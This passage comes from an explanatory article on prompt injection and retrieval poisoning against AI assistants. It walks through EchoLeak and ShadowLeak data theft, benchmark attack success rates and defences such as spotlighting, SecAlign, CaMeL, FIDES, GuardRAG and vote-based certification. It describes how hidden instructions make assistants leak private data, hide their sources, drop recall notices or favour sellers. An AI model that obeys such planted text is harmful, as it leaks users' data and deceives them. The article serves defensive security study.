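
Microsoft had protections against outside links and images, but the researchers found gaps in them. The email also contained an instruction never to mention it, so Copilot did not list it as a source.

The email exploited the same ambiguity as the page with the phone number. Its directions looked harmless when addressed to a person, but Copilot treated them as instructions. Ravia suggests looking at the effect instead of the wording. An email from outside the company caused the model to use data from inside it, which he calls an "LLM scope violation". This test would catch EchoLeak however the attacker phrased it, but would miss a hidden line that only makes an assistant recommend a shop, since that uses no private data.

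Aim's researchers call the attack zero-click because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but it works only if the employee asks a question that retrieves the email. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but does not say how often. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that also began with an email and collected data from the inbox, but the user had to click a link before the data left. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

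Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, as Information Security Buzz reported. Microsoft rated the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). EchoLeak shows that the theft was possible in a widely used product, but neither Microsoft nor Aim knew of any customer whose data an attacker had taken.

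*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Invisible text in an email directed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so customers might be unable to detect the leak with monitoring software on their own computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there is no evidence of victims.

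Willison argues that this kind of theft is possible whenever a system combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Copilot and Deep Research had all three. An assistant that searches only public pages has little private data to leak apart from the conversation, but a hidden instruction can still change its answers.

### How often current models follow hidden instructions

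Published attack success rates vary with the model, the number of attempts the attacker gets and the safeguards around the model. In its July 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with AI developers and British and American government institutes. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a contest to find hidden instructions that would make agents leak data, destroy files or move money. These attacks were chosen because they worked on several models.

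The table compares the success rate for one attempt with the rate for many. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an older Gray Swan test, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. The last column shows what the rate for many attempts would be if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

| Model | One attempt | Many attempts | If attempts were independent |
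|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The last column uses the formula

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

where *p* is the success rate for one attempt and *n* is the number of attempts. The rate rises with *n* because the attacker needs only one success. The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and further attempts on a resistant scenario achieve little. In another test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its graphical interface. Overall, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, where the rate must have been about 7.5%, and the other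 13 scenarios withstood every attempt.

Which rate matters depends on the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how a target has set up its system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for a company's private assistant. But someone attacking a public assistant can test many drafts from their own account and publish only the one that works, so the victim is exposed to a single attempt.

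Safeguards reduce the rates further. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes that inspect incoming text. In the browser test, Anthropic also used a classifier that can block the model's actions. The table shows Opus 5 in its reasoning mode.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without and with safeguards |
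|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 of 40, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 of 14, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 of 129, 0 of 129 |

The zeros are encouraging, but 129 scenarios can't rule out a rare weakness. An attacker who could succeed in 2% of all such scenarios would still fail in all 129 about 7% of the time. A good result in one setting doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.6% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark, but 29.7% of attempts succeeded in the browser test without safeguards.

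OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra with its safeguards on. This is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on that set and 20.0% on Anthropic's, so at least part of the gap between Astra and Opus 5 may come from the test. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol. These figures look much better than the rate within 15 attempts because they are averages per attempt. VentureBeat found similar mismatches among the safety documents that four developers had published by the spring of 2026.

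Models have improved. VentureBeat reported that attackers given 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 78.6% of the time on a graphical interface, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so they probably come from an earlier run of the test in which Opus 5 later failed one scenario. The attacking software may have changed between the two runs.

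Other benchmarks give higher rates. In May 2026, the third-party leaderboard Wizwand listed success rates from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* page. Both models now have successors.

None of these rates measures the chance that a real user will suffer an attack, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes about OpenAI's figures. For RAG, one reason is that the tests mostly measure whether a model follows a hidden instruction once it has seen it. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the model always saw the instruction, whereas a planted page first has to be retrieved. The Gray Swan attacks, however, aim at drastic actions such as deleting data. A model may be more likely to follow a line that merely favours one shop, because the user asked for shop recommendations.

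### Instructions about other passages

A hidden instruction can cause omission or promotion without changing the ranking. In the car-seat example, the assistant reads the regulator's notice (0.82), the maker's notice (0.78) and a shop page (0.74). Crowding out both notices takes three planted pages, but one page that scores 0.75 could be enough if it tells the model to disregard recall notices. That page would replace only the shop page. Both notices would remain in the context, but a model that obeyed the instruction would leave them out of its answer. An operator who checked the search results would find the right documents and might conclude that retrieval was working.

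The drawback for the attacker is that the model may not obey. Crowding out works even on a model that ignores every hidden instruction.

Promotion works the same way. An instruction to treat one seller's page as the most reliable source gives that page more influence without raising its retrieval score. The page must already be in the context, unless the model can run another search to find it.

Some blocker documents in the jamming experiments contained such instructions, which made models refuse to answer despite having good evidence. Rijo describes StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark that tested two web agents on shopping tasks. Indirect injections succeeded in 41.67% to 68.16% of cases. In some of them, the agent passed over a competing seller but still gave the shopper an acceptable recommendation, so the shopper would have no reason to complain and the competitor would probably never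 find out.

In a separate StakeBench test, the researchers changed only a product's image, and the agent's selection rate for that product rose from 10% to 76.67%. An image can persuade without giving a command, so this result may be better classed as misleading evidence than as a hidden instruction, though the effect on competing sellers is the same either way.

### Use outside research

Microsoft found 31 companies writing instructions for other people's assistants through links intended to alter an assistant's memory, although those instructions arrived in the user's prompt, not in a retrieved page. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that white text on a white background, an old trick for influencing search engines, has appeared in a US court filing. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*,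 reports that criminals are developing indirect injection tools to use against AI agents.

Building a tool shows intent, and hidden text in a document suggests that someone has tried the method. Neither shows that a model followed the instructions or that anyone lost money or data. Rijo overstates what happened by calling EchoLeak the first industrial-scale casualty of prompt injection, since no customer is known to have lost anything.

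A lack of known victims is weak evidence that attacks are rare, since a successful injection can produce an ordinary-looking answer that doesn't cite the planted document. The companies that run the assistants are better placed to investigate. If they keep the retrieved passages with the answers, they could search the passages for hidden instructions and check whether the model's next action matched those instructions or the user's request.

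## Keeping retrieved text from giving instructions

A retrieval-augmented system should use retrieved text as information for its answer without following instructions in it. For example, an assistant can learn a price from a supplier's offer, but nothing in the offer should be able to make it send an email. Language models don't follow this rule by default, so engineers try to enforce it by marking the retrieved text, training the model to ignore instructions in it, or using software around the model to limit what it can do.

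Many tests of these methods use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Researchers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, then measure how often the attack succeeds and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. Both scores matter because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack without being useful.

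### Marking the text

An operator can put delimiters (special symbols) before and after each passage and tell the model not to obey anything between them. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) groups this method with two stronger ones under the name spotlighting. In datamarking, software replaces every space in the passage with an unusual character, so the whole text is marked. In encoding, software converts the passage into a code such as base64, which looks like a random string of letters and digits, and the model must decode it.

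The researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When asked to summarise the documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the hidden instruction at least half the time. A warning in the prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

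Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding did, because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text well, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

An attacker who knows the delimiters can write a fake closing delimiter and put an instruction after it. Datamarking is harder to imitate if the software first removes the marking character from incoming text. But the attacks tested were all variations on one simple trick, and the models tested date from 2023.

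The reason spotlighting works is also uncertain. Hines and colleagues designed it as a continuous signal of where the text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested Google's Gemini models with a version that inserts a marker every eight characters. It found that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases, which made the model less likely to treat them as commands. If that is right, the model still isn't distinguishing text by its source, and it might follow an instruction in unusual words.

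Newer models resist more injected instructions on their own, so defensive prompting has fewer attacks left to prevent. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports tests of a DeepSeek chat model on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Defensive wording in the prompt cut the attack success rate from 4.3% to 1.9%, and the model completed about as many tasks with the wording (87.7%) as without it (86.6%). Such wording is easy to add and worth including, but operators can't rely on it as a trust boundary.

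### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

A model can be trained to understand what the marks mean. The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues described in 2024, trains a model to rank the sources of text in its context, with the developer's instructions at the top and retrieved text at the bottom. StruQ puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate fields. The software that assembles the context stops text in the data field from closing that field and opening another, and the model is trained to ignore any instruction in the data field.

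SecAlign builds on StruQ by training the model on pairs of answers. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give an example in which the user asks for a recipe for a dish, and the data field contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe and the bad answer is about yoga. Training minimises

**−log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)) ] )**

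where *x* is the context with the planted question, *y₊* is the good answer, *y₋* is the bad one, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and *π₀* is the probability that the original model gave it. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from the original. The expression gets smaller as the recipe becomes more likely, and the yoga answer less likely, than they were before training.

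Models trained with SecAlign learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, because the training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. This flaw appeared only in larger tests. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and a model trained this way returned an empty answer when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning instead. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.3 70B. WASP tests web browsing, and InjecAgent and SEP are other benchmarks of hidden instructions.

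| Measure | Original model | Trained, instruction at the end | Trained, instruction at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP, tasks completed | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| WASP, attack success | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| SEP, attack success | 99.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

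The model in the middle column has the best security scores but is the least useful. The last column is a much better result, although the rise in completed AgentDojo tasks is odd, since the training was not meant to improve this.

The outcome also depends on which model wrote the training answers. Both trained versions learned from answers written by the original model. When Chen and colleagues used answers from the stronger GPT-5 instead, attack success rose to 28.5% on InjecAgent and 36.2% on SEP. They think the model was then partly learning to copy GPT-5's style.

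A trained model takes no extra computation to run and requires no change to how the assistant works. But only someone who can train the model can use this method, so an operator who rents a commercial model depends on its developer to do the training. A model trained to ignore commands can still be affected by other harmful text, as StruQ was by the gibberish blockers in the jamming tests.

Some recent commercial models resist the standard attacks without added defences. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. GPT-4.1 followed the hidden instructions in 36.1% of attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24.6%, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. But defences based on prompts or training remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). In a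 large test cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues, adaptive attacks had some success against every leading model covered.

### Separating the planner from the reader

The other approach assumes that the model will sometimes obey a hidden instruction and limits what it can do as a result. It applies the old security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the permissions it needs.

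AgentDojo includes a crude version of this, a tool filter. Before the agent reads any data, the model picks the tools the task needs and the filter removes the rest. In the DeepSeek tests, no attack succeeded with the filter on, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the controller stores the summary under a name such as $VAR2 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then direct the controller to display $VAR2, but never reads the summary itself.

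Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes assistants less pleasant to use. A single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection.

Simon Willison's dual LLM pattern had a gap that he didn't see until Google DeepMind published a successor, CaMeL, in 2025. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model can't read the notes, so the quarantined model has to find the address. A hidden instruction in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the wrong person, even though the privileged model's plan was correct.

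CaMeL closes this gap by recording where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter, which runs the program, labels every value with its sources and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, a rule written in advance that allows or blocks the action.

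### One request through CaMeL

Suppose a buyer at a company asks an assistant, "Email me a summary of the supplier's latest offer." The offer contains a hidden instruction to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The privileged model might write this plan, modelled on an example in Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*:

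```
offer = find_latest_offer(supplier)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this offer", offer)
send_email(to=buyer_address, body=summary)
```

The system then works through the request as follows:

1. **Planning.** The privileged model writes all three lines from the buyer's request and a description of the tools. Nobody has opened the offer yet, so its text can't influence the plan.
2. **Fetching.** The interpreter runs the first line and stores the offer. The label records that it came from the supplier and that the buyer may read it.
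3. **Reading.** The quarantined model receives the offer, including the hidden instruction. It may try to obey, but it has no tools and no access to the customer list. All it can do is write something into the summary.
4. **Labelling.** The summary was made from the offer, so the interpreter gives it the same source and the same permitted readers.
5. **Checking.** The policy looks at the email before it goes out. The address came from the buyer's own account, and the buyer may read the offer, so the policy allows it.

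The customer list stays where it is because no line of the program fetches it. This protection works even if no one recognises the hidden instruction.

If the buyer had asked the assistant to send the summary to the contact named in the offer, the address would carry the supplier's label. The policy could then block the email or ask the buyer to confirm the address.

The plan would need more care if it also gave the quarantined model last year's prices to compare with the offer. When the buyer opened the email, after CaMeL's last check, a manipulated summary could leak those prices through an image link, as in EchoLeak. Willison's 2023 proposal addresses this by letting assistants output only links and images that match an approved list.

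CaMeL can also fail to protect a system that splits work among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated the other two. All three ran CaMeL. The coordinating agent pasted a summary of the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database then made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool.

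### Tracking trust and secrecy with FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES tracks labels too, but its planner works one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value a label with two parts. One part says whether the value is trusted, and the other lists its permitted readers. When the system combines values *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are, and

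**readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)**

so only people who may read both values may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two.

FIDES bases its policies on these labels. The agent may take an action with real consequences only if trusted text led to the decision, and it may send information only to people on that information's list of readers. FIDES can allow the buyer's email even though the body is untrusted, because the decision to send it comes from the buyer's request.

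FIDES shows the planner trusted results in full but hides untrusted ones behind names. This is a problem when the planner's next step depends on the contents of an untrusted document. For instance, the buyer might ask the assistant to book a meeting if the supplier proposes one in the offer. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer only yes or no, then show the planner that answer. The supplier still influences the decision but can't pass an instruction to the planner through a single yes or no.

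With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. The benchmark's automatic check had counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them and found them miscounted. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
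|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows why hiding untrusted text helps. Without hiding, one untrusted email makes the agent's whole context untrusted, and the policies block most of what the agent tries next. Even with hiding, FIDES completed about half of the tasks on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some tasks failed because GPT-4o had trouble using named values. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

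### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Published scores for CaMeL vary too much to justify choosing or rejecting it on the basis of any one of them. *TraceGrant* (2026), *SecureClaw* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) each present a competing system and compare it with CaMeL on AgentDojo.

| Comparison | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *TraceGrant* | 1.48% | About 75% |
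| *The LLMbda Calculus*, banking tasks, policies off | 5 of 622 | 69% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, banking tasks, policies on | 0 of 588 | 37.5% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |

Developers of a rival system have little reason to tune CaMeL well, and the tests used different models and settings. The two banking rows are the most informative because they come from the same team and the same two models, though some of the attacked runs did not finish. Separating the planner from the reader alone stopped more than 99% of the attacks. Turning on the policies stopped the rest but nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

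The policies may still be worth their drawbacks in general. In about two thirds of the banking cases, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call for, so a fixed plan was certain to block it. Real attackers who knew about CaMeL would choose the other kind of attack, in which the plan already includes a payment or a message and they only have to change the recipient.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Planning without seeing the data is difficult, and stronger models seem to do it better. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, since the privileged model can't look at an example.

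### A safe plan with a false summary

In the buyer's case, CaMeL guarantees that the offer can't trigger an action the buyer didn't request, but not that the summary is true. A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model leave out a cancellation charge, and the buyer would receive a misleading email that had passed every check. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in FIDES, and give the example of an email that makes the model write an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message body to be trusted too, but then the assistant could never send a summary of anything a supplier wrote.

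The offer might also state a false price or be a forgery with a newer date. The labels would correctly show which document the summary came from, but the buyer would still be wrong about the price.

False evidence can cause an action if the plan makes the action depend on it. Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to place an order if the new price is below £20. The plan then has two branches, one that places the order and one that doesn't. The supplier can't add steps to the plan, but it can trigger the order by giving a false price of £19. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it with fake buttons that mislead an agent operating a computer.

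Some requests let retrieved text control the agent entirely. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In the *LLMbda Calculus* tests, CaMeL's privileged model responded by writing a program with a branch for every tool, so that the file's contents could trigger any of them. With the policies off, the attack succeeded. In another task, the agent has to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker replaces the text with a different payment request. Label tracking can block this only by forbidding payments based on the file, which also blocks the genuine bill. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems failed on cases like these, and concludes that such cases mark a limit of the whole approach.

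### Will training be enough?

One argument that training will solve the problem is how fast attack rates have fallen. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a test where GPT-4.1 obeyed more than a third. Training also leaves the assistant free to change its plan as it reads, which a research agent has to do. It can protect the summary too, since a quarantined model that ignores instructions in data would report the cancellation charge, whereas CaMeL would not prevent the omission.

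Limits on privilege also make work for people, who have to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies often require users' approval, users will start to click "yes" without reading, as Willison warns.

He still holds that only such limits can make these assistants safe, because "in application security 99% is a failing grade" and an attacker will search for the 1% that works. Zero successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks than those in the benchmark might do better. Engineers can inspect a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts and know how it will handle an attack nobody has thought of, which they can't do with a trained model.

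Willison (2025) describes *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, in which 11 researchers from companies and universities propose patterns that deliberately prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. Chen and colleagues present Meta-SecAlign, their training-based defense, as an initial step and expect developers to combine it with filters and restrictions on actions.

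Limits are most justified for actions that are harmful and hard to undo, such as making a payment or releasing private files. An assistant that only answers questions from public pages has few privileges to remove, so training protects it more than CaMeL would. For assistants in between, the case for limits depends largely on how many tasks they prevent. If stronger models keep reducing that number, as they did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, operators will have less reason to rely on training alone.

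## Filtering, voting and tracing

Limiting an assistant's tools doesn't stop it from repeating a false claim. When some passages are false, the system can filter them out before the model reads them, or have the model answer from each passage separately and take a vote among the answers. If both fail and somebody reports the wrong answer, the operator can try to trace it to the passage that caused it.

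### Filtering passages that are too alike

An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually writes them all to match that question and support the same false answer, so their embeddings are close together. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, checked this for three attacks on three collections. In 896 of 900 cases, the planted passages were closer on average to each other than to the genuine ones. Their filter has three steps:

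1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and drops any that is almost identical to a higher-ranked one.
2. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest jump. The middle of the jump becomes the threshold for grouping passages into clusters. If the threshold is above about 0.7, the filter groups nothing.
3. It scores every cluster of three or more passages and removes the one with the highest score.

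The score is

**S = cos(q, μ) · log(n + 1) · 1/(σ + ε)**

where *q* is the question's embedding, *μ* is the centre of the cluster, *n* is the number of passages in it, *σ* is their average distance from the centre and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The most suspicious cluster is one that is relevant, large and tight.

In one example, the question is what title a football federation gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The answer is World's Best Goalkeeper, but five planted passages give it as World's Best Defender. The nearest-neighbour distances were 0.32 to 0.36 for the planted passages and 0.61 to 0.95 for the other five. These distances gave a threshold of 0.49, and the filter grouped the five planted passages and removed them.

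When five of the ten passages were planted, GuardRAG cut the attack success rate from 77–87% to 2–8% on Llama 2 13B and from 23–40% to 0–8% on GPT-4o. On average, it removed at most 10% of the genuine passages in these attacks.

The filter removed many more genuine passages when they agreed with each other. In a test without an attack, Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages to the collection. The filter removed 35.6% of the genuine passages, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on the original collection. Several news sites reporting a product recall in their own words could produce the same pattern.

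Jiao and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker split the five planted passages into two groups with different content, and the filter still cut the success rate from 76% to 6%. In the second, stronger attack, the attacker wrote 15 candidates and used feedback from the filter to choose five that were spread out but still ranked well. The filter then removed 72% of the planted passages, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the filter.

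An attacker could also plant fewer passages. GuardRAG never removes a cluster of fewer than three passages, so a single passage like those in CorruptRAG would usually get through. If three genuine notices contradicted it in similar words, the filter might remove the notices instead.

### Filtering by influence

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, look for a single passage with an unusual effect on the answer. Like Guo's citation check, their filter compares the model's answer from all five retrieved passages with its answers when one passage is missing. Each passage receives the score

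**A = (1 − s) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔH)**

where *s* is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and *ΔH* is the amount by which the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The score is high if removing the passage changes the answer or makes the model more certain. The filter discards the highest-scoring passage before the final answer. RAGuard also trains the retriever to rank false rewrites below the originals, but that training alone did not stop every attack.

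In tests on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, the filter cut the attack success rate from 5–10% to zero. The samples were small, because the rate covers only the questions for which the search returned a planted passage (69 in one test and 190 in the other). Without the filter, only 5 to 13 attacks succeeded in each condition, and Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once. Zero successes in 69 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%.

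With the trained retriever and 30% of the collection poisoned, the filter also reduced the share of questions with the correct passage in the top five from 31.8% to 27.4%. Genuine passages can influence the answer too. If only the regulator's notice mentions a recall, leaving it out changes the answer from yes to no, so the notice may get the highest score.

The filter can miss planted passages that agree with each other. If two pages claim that the recall has ended, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither looks suspicious. Kumar and colleagues call this the most plausible way to evade their filter but have not yet measured it. GuardRAG needs at least three planted passages to find a cluster, and RAGuard works best against one, so two that agree might get past both filters even if an operator ran them together.

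### What a filter's tests leave out

Kumar and colleagues list six kinds of attack that their tests do not cover. The examples in the table are invented.

| Excluded attack | What it could look like for the car seat |
|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | A shop lifts favourable reviews for a question about comfort |
| Instructions in documents | Hidden text tells the model to recommend one shop |
| Flooding the search | Pages about washing the seat cover crowd out the recall notice |
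| Backdoor triggers | A planted page ranks high only when the question contains a certain phrase |
| Manipulated queries | A shared prompt steers the search towards planted pages |
| White-box attacks | Software tunes a page's wording to the retriever's parameters |

The remaining threat is a false factual claim, on a question with one right answer, in a system that searches by embeddings. Kumar and colleagues also have not tested the filter on PoisonedRAG's passages. The attack success rate of zero therefore covers only a small part of the problem. Some of the excluded attacks are only untested, and the filter might catch a few of them by accident. It cannot counter flooding, even in principle, because it can only examine passages that the search returned.

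Other filters depend just as heavily on how the attacker writes. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks on 50 retrieved passages. The first re-embeds the passages with a different encoder, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second discards passages whose opening words nearly repeat the question. The third uses a language model to judge whether each passage contradicts the model's prior knowledge. Against PoisonedRAG, the first two checks together cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. The second check alone cut it to 4%, because PoisonedRAG copies the question into the passage.

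When the attacker paraphrased the question instead, the planted passages still ranked in the top 50, and the second check caught almost none of them. The attack succeeded 45% of the time with no defence, 32% with the first two checks and 15% with all three. The third check added 16 to 19 seconds per question. In the same test, the first check dropped about 17 of the 50 passages per question. Only two or three of those could have been planted, and the rest were genuine, though many were probably irrelevant.

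*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) filters retrieved passages by using each one as a new query. A planted passage resembles both the question and the other planted passages, so it returns results in much the same order as the question did. Genuine passages usually return a different list. The paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about the filter.

Most of these signals are side effects of how attackers write, and legitimate text can contain them too. The third check in TRIS comes closest to testing whether a claim is true, but it depends on what the model learned in training. The check produced no result for ten questions about events after the training data ended.

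### Reading passages separately and voting

Voting limits the effect of each false passage that gets through. In RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model reads each passage alone and gives a separate answer, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of the answers. Software then combines the answers. In one version, it extracts keywords from them, keeps those that enough answers share, and gives the model only these keywords for its final answer.

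A plain majority vote shows why isolation helps. Suppose the model reads ten passages separately. Eight support answer X, one supports answer Y and one supports neither. An attacker then replaces some of the X passages with planted ones that support Y.

| Passages replaced | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Silent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | X |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | X |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Y |

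Each replacement takes a vote from X and gives one to Y, so the lead shrinks by two. If *a* passages support X and *b* support Y, then X is certain to win as long as the number of planted passages, *m*, satisfies

**m < (a − b)/2**

In the example, (8 − 1)/2 is 3.5, so X survives any three planted passages. This limit assumes the worst case, since a planted passage that displaces the silent passage shrinks the lead by only one.

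A result of this kind is a certified guarantee, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. It holds whatever the planted passages say, so it covers attacks nobody has invented yet and attackers who know exactly how the vote works. A filter's test results, by contrast, cover only the attacks researchers tried.

The operator sees only the votes after any attack, but can sometimes tell from them who would have won without it. Three planted passages can shift the lead by at most six, so if X leads by seven or more in the final count, X would have won without them too.

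The guarantee covers only the answer's stability, so the answer may still be wrong. If eight of the ten passages predate a recall, a genuine new notice from the regulator loses to the outdated answer by eight votes to one. The same limit on a single passage's influence helps against CorruptRAG, whose passages claim that other sources are outdated. Because the model reads each passage separately, such a claim can't discredit the others and counts as a single vote.

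### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on a limit on how many planted passages reach the top k. That limit may not hold. In Sung and colleagues' test, all five planted documents reached the top ten for every question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) write in *Who Taught the Lie?* that RobustRAG fails when more than half of the retrieved passages are false, but in the example above, four false passages out of ten changed the result.

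The correct answer's lead may also be small before an attack. In the CorruptRAG tests, usually fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. If two passages support it and the other three support no answer, one planted passage can force a tie by replacing one of the two.

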